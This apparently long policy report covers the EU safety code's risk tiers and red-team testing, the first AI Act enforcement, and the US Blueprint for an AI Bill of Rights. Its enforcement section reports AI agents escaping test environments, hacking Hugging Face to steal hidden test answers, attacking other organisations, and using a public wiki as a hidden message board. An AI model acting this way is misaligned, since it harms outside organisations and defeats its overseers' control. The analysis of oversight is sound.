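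Testers also need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Many developers have a "helpful-only" version, not trained to refuse requests. Testing it shows what an attacker could get by stealing the model or defeating its safeguards. Separate tests on the protected model show how well those safeguards withstand attack.

Outside evaluators must take part in this testing alongside the company's own staff. They must be financially and operationally independent of the company and have expertise in the risk concerned. Under one of two exceptions, a company can do without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no one qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

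The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. This saves work when a company releases a smaller version of a model it has already assessed. But the basis for skipping outside tests is weaker if the reference model was released before July 2025. That model need not have gone through the chapter's full assessment. The company only needs to know it well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

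After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and both versions' written reasoning where available. It cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay their publications by more than 30 business days. The "similarly safe" exception applies here too.

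### Risk tiers and the decision to release

A company uses *risk tiers* to make decisions based on its test results. For each of the four compulsory risks, it defines tiers according to what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the current model has reached. The company then explains which safeguards each tier requires and why the remaining risk would be acceptable.

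The company must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss capabilities, models can improve after release and safeguards can fail. If any individual risk, or the overall risk, is unacceptable, the company must not proceed. It has to add safeguards and assess the model again, and it may need to restrict or withdraw a model that is already available.

Some safeguards aim to prevent misuse, for example by filtering training data, blocking dangerous requests or limiting access to vetted users. Others protect the model's parameters from theft. Security must at least aim to withstand insiders and a criminal team comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. Companies must also plan for any other attackers they expect, though the chapter does not expressly name hostile states. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less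 capable than one anyone can download, because an attacker would gain little by stealing it.

### A worked example: cyber offence

Suppose a developer is about to train a model with 1 trillion parameters. This figure is invented because the chapter sets no numerical limits.

The developer's framework measures cyber capability with 20 practice networks, each resembling a mid-sized company's network. A model is in tier 1 if it can break into fewer than 4 of them without human help, tier 2 if it can break into 4 to 11, and tier 3 if it can break into 12 or more. A tier 2 model needs a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks, and the developer will release the model only if testers defeat the filter in fewer than 2% of attempts. The developer will not offer a tier 3 model to the public.

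The developer must assess the risk of cyber offence, and starts by writing a scenario. For example, a criminal group with little technical skill might use the model to lock hospital records in several countries and demand a ransom. The developer then studies past attacks of this kind and what publicly available models can already do for such a group.

It then tests the helpful-only version. With a simple set-up, the model breaks into 3 networks, which would put it in tier 1. When an outside evaluator adds standard hacking software and gives the model more time, it breaks into 7. The second result counts because the criminals could obtain the same software. The model is therefore in tier 2, 5 networks short of tier 3. The developer judges this margin wide enough for the improvements it expects over the next six months.

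Next, outside testers attack the filter and get past it in 9 of 150 attempts, or 6%. This risk is unacceptable under the developer's own criteria, so the developer has to delay the release. It retrains the filter and limits the most sensitive functions to vetted security companies.

In the second round the testers fail in all 100 attempts. This looks like success, but it is not enough to show that the true rate is below 2%. When none of n independent attempts succeeds, a common approximation puts the upper end of a 95% confidence interval at 3/n:

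3 / 100 = 3%

A further 200 failures bring the total to 300 and the upper limit down to 1%. Real attackers learn from each other, so their attempts are not independent and the true risk could be higher. The developer therefore monitors use of the model for signs of attacks as well. It concludes that the cyber risk is acceptable, repeats the process for the other risks, and releases the model once it judges the overall risk acceptable too.

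Another developer could have set the limit at 10% and released the model after the first round. The chapter would require the developer to justify that limit but does not prohibit it.

### What the AI Office receives

The developer records all of this in a *model report*, which must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The report includes all test results relevant to understanding the risks, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports by outside evaluators. It also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

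The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can accept the full report up to 15 business days late if it believes the company is acting in good faith. In that case, the company must immediately provide an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model and any developments that materially change the wider risks.

The chapter does not require the AI Office to approve a model before its release. If the report arrives on launch day, officials cannot study it before the release, although they may already know a good deal from the framework and their discussions with the company.

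The company must update the report if something undermines the report's reasoning, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. For its most capable models, it must provide an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The chapter replaces Article 55's "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines, which run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved, directly or indirectly. The company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

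| Type of harm | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

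The first report covers basic facts such as the dates, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. If the incident continues, the company must send further reports at least every four weeks. A final report, with an analysis of the root cause, is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

Companies have longer to report a death than a power cut. This may be because a failing power grid or an active cyberattack can do more damage every hour, so an early warning is more useful. It may also take longer to establish whether a chatbot contributed to a death.

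When companies report an incident, they must include any pattern of near misses that is probably connected to it, but they don't have to report each near miss. Samwald and colleagues add that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report one.

### Who signed, and who refused

In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The safety chapter applies only to the few signatories that provide models with systemic risk.

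xAI signed the safety chapter alone. According to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), xAI said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions went too far.

Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, announced the decision eight days after the code came out (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He said that the code created legal uncertainty and that some measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach*). He also argued that it could slow AI progress in Europe and affect European companies (The Decoder, *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*).

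Kaplan has a point about scope, because the safety chapter includes outside evaluators, forecasts of future capabilities and a "healthy risk culture", none of which Article 55 mentions. The drafters could answer that a company can hardly assess large risks well without such measures. In any case, the code binds only companies that sign it. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a company that doesn't sign still has to comply with Article 55 and has less guidance on how to do so.

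A company that has not signed the code, or has signed only part of it, must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Meta must do this for every duty, and xAI only for those on transparency and copyright. Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that companies outside the code can also expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones, while signatories receive more trust.

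For the first year, until August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission can now fine any provider that breaches its duties, whether or not it signed.

Signing the code does not guarantee that a company complies with the law, and the code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Under Article 55, only harmonised standards, which are formal European technical standards, create a presumption of conformity, although *Regulating AI Agents* describes the code as creating one too. The code's practical benefit is that it shows companies which measures the Commission considers adequate.

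### Should companies set their own limits?

The most important objection to the safety chapter is that it lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies profit from releasing models, and one that sets strict limits may lose business to a rival with looser ones. The chapter even lets a company estimate a risk with a single word, such as "moderate".

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter of November 2026 whose signatories include the think tanks The Future Society and Pour Demain and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, which the AI Office largely has to take on trust. They urge the EU to build the capacity to check claims about training compute and test results.

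The drafters' reasoning has to be pieced together from the texts. The chapter's recitals describe finding the best safety methods as "an evolving challenge" and leave room for companies to develop better ones. A drafters' note in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they left out key performance indicators (fixed measures of success) and sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Companies therefore had to choose a number, justify it and show their evidence, rather than meet one set by the drafters.

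This is a reasonable answer for loss of control, because nobody has a reliable measure of how likely a model is to escape human direction, and a number fixed in 2025 might have been obsolete within months. The answer is less convincing for the other risks, where the drafters could have set a minimum standard without settling every detail. For example, they could have barred companies from releasing a model that gives untrained people substantial help in making a biological weapon. The chapter identifies this as a risk but does not define how much help is too much.

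Companies' freedom has limits. The recitals invoke the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, and the chapter requires frameworks to be at least state of the art. More importantly, the duty in Article 55 to mitigate systemic risks applies whatever a company's framework permits, so the AI Office can argue that a company broke the law even if it followed its own framework.

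To make that argument well, the AI Office must be able to examine the evidence. Its AI safety team had 38 staff in July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The team can ask for more samples of test results and compare the company's account with outside evaluators' reports. But a small team will find it hard to repeat a frontier developer's tests, and, as the open letter points out, a justification is worth much less if nobody can check it.

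### Should the reports stay confidential?

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information from them. The Act's confidentiality rules protect the full versions. Outside researchers may therefore be unable to tell whether a company's limits are stricter than its competitors', or whether it has relaxed them.

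The drafters defend confidentiality by arguing that EU law already protects trade secrets and that full publication could weaken the safeguards. A report that explains how testers defeated a filter would help criminals. Confidentiality may also lead to franker reports, since few companies would publish their development plans for the next six months.

These reasons justify keeping parts of a report secret, but they hardly apply to the limits. An attacker gains little by knowing that a company will tolerate a 2% failure rate, while researchers could use that number to compare companies. California, by contrast, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks.

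Outside evaluators partly make up for this secrecy. They control the publication of their findings, subject to their confidentiality agreements, so the public can learn some test results from someone other than the company. The chapter also discourages retaliation against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities. Neither measure reliably shows outsiders how much risk a company has decided to accept.

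## The EU's first enforcement test: AI agents that left their test environments

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, a year after those duties took effect. In late July, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such tests, so the first case may show how much of a developer's work before release the law covers.

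### The powers the Commission gained

Four articles of the Act set out what the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can do to a provider:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code.
- Article 93 lets it require a provider to meet its duties or reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
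- Article 101 lets it fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The maximum fine is €15 million only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of any larger turnover exceeds that amount. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum fine at more than €9 billion.

The Commission can also fine a provider that ignores a request for information, refuses access to a model, or gives a false, incomplete or misleading answer, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). These fines are necessary because developers hold most of the evidence. Suppose a company's logs show that it ignored warnings about an insecure test environment. If the Commission could fine it only for the insecure environment, the company would do best to withhold the logs and hope nobody could prove the breach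 without them. A separate fine for withholding them removes much of that advantage.

The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", informal discussions in which it asks providers how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these its first tool of choice for assessing compliance and helping providers improve, and reserves the formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. This makes some sense while methods of testing models are still developing, and a company may fix a problem sooner if it isn't preparing to fight an order in court. But outsiders can't see what the company has promised.

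The Act also provides for a more formal "structured dialogue" before the Commission demands access or orders measures. If a provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by changing their behaviour without a finding that they broke the law.

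### The case so far

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the agent was trying to cheat on its test by stealing the hidden answers. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained about the OpenAI case: "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

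The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, later examined the Hugging Face breach. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) draws the immediate lesson that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel is more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they do. Regulators can act on the security failures much more easily, because inspectors know how to check a network but nobody has a dependable way to check a model's goals.

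In August, the Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the Act (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Accounts differ on whether all of these companies had to answer questions about security. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) says that only selected developers of the most advanced models did, and that the wider group received questions about copyright. The security questions covered how companies protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, what access outside evaluators get, what companies do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release.

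OpenAI and Anthropic may not have been among the first recipients. Cornelißen reports that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, and the Commission was already talking to both.

More incidents came to light in September. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and the Commission said two days later that it had received an incident report. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because Article 55 forbids undue delay in reporting, and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks. On 11 September researchers described an attack that OpenAI agents had carried out in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Regnier told journalists the same day that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw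 or even recall AI models".

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites Euronews as reporting that the AI Office had judged these documents insufficient. The Office therefore seems to have followed its stated order of trying informal contact before compulsion.

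On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission had wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. By 6 December the Commission had announced no formal proceedings and no finding that either company broke the law.

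### Does the Act cover a company's own tests?

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development activity before a model goes on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On this reading, a company that tests an unreleased model has no obligations to the AI Office for that activity, even if the test goes wrong. It must still obey other laws, such as those against hacking.

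The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which Article 3 defines as a temporary trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data. An unplanned escape doesn't fit that definition, even if it reaches a live platform such as Hugging Face. A test that deliberately mixed simulated and live parts would be harder to classify. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, which concerns medical AI, gives simulated environments supplemented with live data as one way a developer might try to remain exempt.

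A Commission official made a different argument to Euronews, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping a laboratory.

The comparison is a reason why someone should be held responsible for the damage, but it is hard to find this rule in the Act. An effect on the EU market is part of the definition of systemic risk, so it helps determine how serious a risk is, but it does not end the exemption. The exemption ends when a company places a model on the market or a system goes into service, and both normally involve supplying something for use. Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent was put into service.

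The Commission's rule on internal use partly supports the official's argument. Under that rule, a model can count as placed on the market if a company's internal use of it affects the rights of people in the EU. Euronews reported that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU. If the agent exposed their personal data, the Commission could argue that their rights were affected. However, the rule is about companies that use a model in their own operations, and it rests on a recital, which can help to interpret an article but cannot override it.

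The duty to assess risks gives the Commission a better argument. Virkkunen says that the Act covers a model's entire lifecycle (Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, 2026), and people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 supports this, because its duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks includes risks from development. Article 52 can require a company to notify the Commission before it has trained the model. Under Recital 115, providers should report serious incidents caused by "the development or use" of a model. These provisions would have much less effect if the Act covered nothing before release.

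Defenders of the exemption can reply that the provisions would still have some effect, because companies keep developing models after release and a dangerous capability that arises in training can cause harm later. In addition, Article 55 binds providers, and a company becomes a model's provider by putting it on the market.

These articles probably fit together best if a model comes under the Act only when its developer releases it. The developer must then be able to show that it dealt with the risks from development, and an escape during testing is evidence that it did not. The AI Office would judge the risk assessment, using the test as evidence, which respects Article 2(8) better than claiming authority over the test itself.

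If so, a lot depends on which models were involved and when they went on sale. One of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. The Next Web reports that developers had ranked it against rival models on a coding leaderboard in July, which suggests it was already publicly available. If OpenAI was selling Sol in the EU when the incident happened, an exemption for testing before release is unlikely to cover it. But Euronews reports that both incidents took place before the models reached the EU market, in which case the Commission would have to rely on what the companies released afterwards.

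Under this reading, a developer could keep its most dangerous model for internal research and avoid the Act's duties on it. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish models and code alongside their papers may be liable. A public upload can therefore attract duties that a private test of a much more powerful model does not. Scannell may well be right that the law "never envisaged" agents escaping from tests, but the remedy would be to amend it.

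The timing of the breaches could also make fines harder to impose. The breaches of Hugging Face and of Anthropic's three targets happened before 2 August 2026, when Article 101 began to apply. The duties themselves were already in force, but the companies could argue that the Commission cannot fine them for earlier conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case over anything that continued or happened after 2 August, such as a late incident report, a misleading answer to the October requests, or a test environment that remained insecure.

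### Staff, access and speed

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026. Of these, 38 were in its AI safety team and 34 worked on regulation and compliance. Other counts of the safety staff are similar. The Next Web gives 36, and Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, quotes Virkkunen's figure of over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds. More than 30 companies were answering requests, so the office had roughly one safety specialist per company.

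The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Even if everyone in the safety and compliance teams and all the new staff did only this work, the total would be 110.

The AI Office can partly make up for the shortage by choosing its targets. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, argues that it should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. The office can also call on the Act's Scientific Panel, whose 60 experts met on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission. An alert from the panel can trigger an evaluation. But most of its members work in academia, so they cannot replace full-time inspectors.

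In the months before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators also struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The AI Office can now compel access if a company refuses.

More staff and better access won't help the AI Office with incidents it never hears about. Members of the Scientific Panel fear that many incidents go unreported, according to Euronews. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential channel that the AI Office has opened for people who work with providers to report violations. The channel may be one of the office's more useful tools, because an employee can report an escape that the company would prefer to keep quiet.

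Enforcement also draws political opposition. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Researchers and civil-society groups have urged the Commission to use its powers anyway, and Touzet expects the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives some idea of the likely pace of enforcement. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's duties applying to the largest platforms, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. Formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in December or January would be about as prompt, and any fine could take much longer.

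## The US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

In October 2022, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Unlike the Act, the Blueprint is a white paper. It is about protecting people from harmful automated decisions, such as an unfair refusal of a job or a loan. The office, which advises the president on science and technology, spent a year gathering views from the public, companies and researchers.

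The Blueprint grew more out of civil rights work than worries about powerful AI. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces its origins to 2014, when a coalition of civil rights groups published principles for "big data". In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in the errors of software that assessed defendants before trial. Companies and governments then issued dozens of sets of AI principles. The Blueprint's principles resemble these, but it adds a long technical companion that explains how to put them into practice.

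### Which systems it covers

The Blueprint uses a two-part test. First, the system must be automated, meaning that it uses computation to determine outcomes, help people make decisions, collect data or otherwise interact with people. Passive infrastructure, such as web hosting, does not count. Second, the system must have the potential to "meaningfully impact" at least one of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
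- equal opportunities, for example in education, housing, credit or employment
- access to critical resources or services, such as healthcare and government benefits

The Blueprint's test does not depend on how advanced the technology is, so it covers a simple formula that decides who gets housing benefit but probably not an advanced chess program. The Blueprint's reasons are that definitions of AI change quickly and that simpler tools can cause the same harms. Its examples include tenant screening, credit scoring, predictive policing and software that claims to detect cheating in exams. Many of these uses are also high-risk under the AI Act, but the Blueprint's list is only illustrative.

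### The five principles

- Safe and effective systems: developers should test and monitor systems, and keep unsafe ones out of use.
- Protection from algorithmic discrimination: systems should not unjustifiably disadvantage people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another characteristic that the law protects.
- Data privacy: systems should collect only the data they need, and people should have control over data about themselves.
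- Notice and explanation: people should know when an automated system affects them, and how and why it contributed to the outcome.
- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: people should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can fix problems.

### What developers should test and publish

The technical companion turns these principles into practical steps for anyone who develops or uses a system.

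| Step | What the companion expects |
| --- | --- |
| Consultation | Early discussions with affected communities and experts, with a record of their concerns |
| Testing before use | Automated and manual tests in conditions close to real use |
| Disparity testing | A comparison of results across demographic groups, before and after launch |
| Monitoring | Regular checks on performance and harm for as long as the system is in use |
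| Independent evaluation | Access for outsiders such as researchers, journalists and auditors, which the developer cannot withdraw without good reason |
| Impact assessment | A report on the disparity tests, any remaining disparities and the steps taken to reduce them |

The Blueprint says developers should compare a system with whatever it would replace, which is often a person. Existing human performance is the minimum the system must reach before launch and maintain afterwards. If it falls short, the options should include not using it.

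Monitoring should check whether a system's predictions are accurate, not just whether its operator agreed with them. Suppose software flags benefit claims as fraudulent, and officials confirm 95% of the flags. That rate is evidence of accuracy only if the officials investigated the claims. If they simply trusted the software, many of the flagged claimants could have been honest.

According to the companion, organisations should publish their reports "whenever possible". If intellectual property, law enforcement or national security concerns prevent this, they should give the information to an oversight body.

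### A worked example: a hiring tool

Suppose a retail chain wants software to rank applicants for warehouse jobs, and a vendor trains a model on the chain's past hiring decisions. The details and figures are invented.

To meet the first principle, the vendor consults job seekers, warehouse staff and civil rights experts. It then tests the tool on applications to the chain's warehouses, because a tool that works for office jobs might not work for warehouse jobs. The chain's recruiters take part in the tests because they will decide how to use the rankings. Of the people recruiters choose without the tool, 70% perform well after six months, and the tool has to match that rate.

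Next, the vendor tests for discrimination. The tool shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women:

300 / 1,000 = 30%

180 / 1,000 = 18%

Women are 60% as likely as men to reach the shortlist. The vendor finds that the model marks down applications that mention women's sports teams. These mentions are a *proxy* for sex, meaning data that closely tracks it. After the vendor removes the proxy and tests again, the rates are 28% and 26%. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy describes a real hiring tool that penalised the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

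The companion does not say whether a gap of two percentage points is small enough. It asks for several measures, including accuracy for each group, equal selection rates, and *calibration*, meaning that a given score predicts the same chance of success in every group. These measures can conflict. If the job requires a forklift licence and a larger share of the male applicants have one, a perfectly accurate tool will shortlist a larger share of men. The vendor has to decide which measure matters most, and the chain should record why any remaining disparity is justified.

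For data privacy, the chain asks applicants only for what the job requires and deletes their answers after a fixed period. Applicants can see and correct their data. Employment is a "sensitive domain" under the Blueprint, so the tool also needs an ethical review before use.

The chain tells applicants in advance that software will rank them, and names the vendor. With the decision or soon afterwards, a rejected applicant receives an explanation that must reflect the factors that actually produced the score. In sensitive domains, the companion also calls for "fully-transparent models", which people can understand by examining them directly. The vendor would find this much easier with a short scoring formula than with a large neural network.

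Finally, where appropriate, an applicant can ask for a recruiter to read the application instead, without penalty. Rejected applicants can appeal to a trained person who can change the result. The chain publishes how many people ask for a human and how long they wait.

### Legal force, then and now

The Blueprint is "non-binding" and "does not constitute U.S. government policy", according to its opening disclaimer. It does not change the meaning of any existing law or create rights that anyone can enforce in court. The retail chain could have ignored it, but would still have had to obey laws against discrimination in hiring.

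The Blueprint is now an archived document of a former administration. The archived copy of its technical companion, the White House's *From Principles to Practice*, is labeled as historical material "frozen in time". The Blueprint was never binding, so President Trump did not need to repeal it, but he revoked President Biden's 2023 order that had directed officials to draw on it.

### How it fits a general-purpose model

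The Blueprint came out the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it is poorly suited to the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Most of the tests depend on knowing how a system will be used. According to the companion, test conditions should mirror real conditions as closely as possible, and each new deployment may need new tests. If the vendor in the example built its tool on a large language model, the vendor could run these tests, but the model's developer could not. The EU's 2021 proposal had the same problem.

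A chatbot can still fall within the Blueprint's scope because it interacts with people and the critical resources in the two-part test include "non-deceptive information about goods and services". Developers are also expected to look for risks from deliberate misuse, but the testing expectations are about whether a system works and treats groups fairly. They do not include testing whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon, which is the main concern of the EU code's safety chapter.

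In other respects the companion asks for more than developers of large language models can deliver. It calls for fully transparent models, but nobody can yet fully explain a large language model's behaviour in advance, so this would, if taken literally, rule out using such models for hiring decisions. The companion says that developers should train on personal data only if this is legal and matches the expectations of the people concerned. Someone who posted on a forum in 2012 is unlikely to have expected the post to be used to train a chatbot. The companion also says that people who withdraw consent should be able to have their data removed, even from models derived from it. Removing data from a trained model is very difficult, as the Italian case against ChatGPT illustrated.

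The Blueprint has little on generated content. It gives "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people, as an example of harm, and says that nobody should develop systems intended to violate other people's safety. Its expectations do not include testing what a general image generator will produce or labelling generated images. One of its concerns about speech is that software will remove too much, and it cites a platform whose automated moderation silenced Black users who quoted and criticised racist messages.

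### Objections and replies

One objection to the Blueprint is that it cannot protect anyone because it is unenforceable. The CHRO Association, which represents human resources executives, called the document a step back from what the White House had promised (*White House Issues "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"*, 2022). Axios doubted that voluntary measures could work while some companies were determined to release products as fast as possible, regardless of the problems (*White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field*, 2022).

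The Blueprint was intended as a starting point. The White House's launch statement, also called *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), suggested that policymakers could write the Blueprint's measures into law and that workers could use it to argue for better conditions. According to Axios, officials expected enforcement to come sector by sector, for example from the housing department over discrimination in house prices. This approach is reasonable, because a science advisory office cannot make law, but it means the Blueprint would protect people only if someone else acted on it.

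The exceptions for the police and security agencies are harder to defend. The disclaimer says the principles do not limit any government agency's lawful activities, and that notice may be inappropriate where it would reveal police sources or methods. The Blueprint adds that courts and civil liberties bodies still oversee these agencies, and that defence and intelligence agencies have their own AI principles.

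Secrecy is reasonable when the police are watching a suspect, who could destroy evidence if warned, but there is less reason to keep the workings of a whole system secret. One of the Blueprint's examples is a predictive policing system that put people on a watch list without explaining why. The Blueprint says that both the police and the public deserve to understand how such a system reaches its conclusions, but its disclaimer weakens the protection for people on such lists.

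Companies could object to the amount of work involved, since even a tool that ranks warehouse applicants needs consultation, repeated testing, an ethical review, staff to hear appeals and regular reports. The Blueprint says that the effort should be proportionate to the possible harm and that many developers already do much of this. It also argues that safety rules for cars have not stopped manufacturers from innovating. That comparison only partly helps, because car makers have detailed standards to follow, while a small software vendor cannot tell from the Blueprint how much testing is enough.

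### From the Blueprint to rules for federal agencies

The Blueprint most clearly influenced how the federal government itself uses AI. The 2023 Biden order required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, to set minimum practices for them, and named the Blueprint as one source for those practices. OMB issued them in March 2024 in memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

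This memorandum was binding. By 1 December 2024, agencies had to apply its practices to AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using the AI, unless they obtained a waiver or extension. The rules also covered systems that agencies bought, so vendors that wanted government customers had a reason to follow them.

Friedler and Selbst compare the Blueprint with the memorandum and find that some sentences on testing are nearly identical. Both documents call for tests to show that a system will work in its real-world context, and both define the affected rights in almost the same words. Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the memorandum, so she is not a neutral judge of the Blueprint's influence, but the matching sentences are strong evidence of it.

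OMB adopted parts of the Blueprint, but its memorandum applied only where an AI system's output was a "principal basis" for a decision, and it largely left privacy to other rules.

In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced OMB memorandum M-24-10 with M-25-21, which merged the categories of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one, called "high-impact" AI.

| | Blueprint (2022) | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
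| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding? | No | Yes, on federal agencies | Yes, on federal agencies |
| Testing before use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Impact assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discrimination | Reduce disparities, even some that are legal | Reduce unlawful discrimination and other harmful bias | Look for adverse impacts, including possible breaches of civil rights law |
| Notice to people who lose out | Yes | Yes | Dropped |
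| Right to opt out | Where appropriate | Yes, with conditions | Dropped |
| Human review or appeal | Yes | Yes, where practicable | Yes |

Agencies still have to stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. They had 365 days to document compliance and must publicly disclose any waivers, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

The change on discrimination may matter most. Friedler and Selbst note that the words "equity" and "bias" no longer appear in the memorandum. Some of the cuts may just be editing, since the new text is 25 pages instead of 34, but Friedler and Selbst think the weakening was probably deliberate. In a separate 2025 order, President Trump also rejected *disparate impact*, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them.

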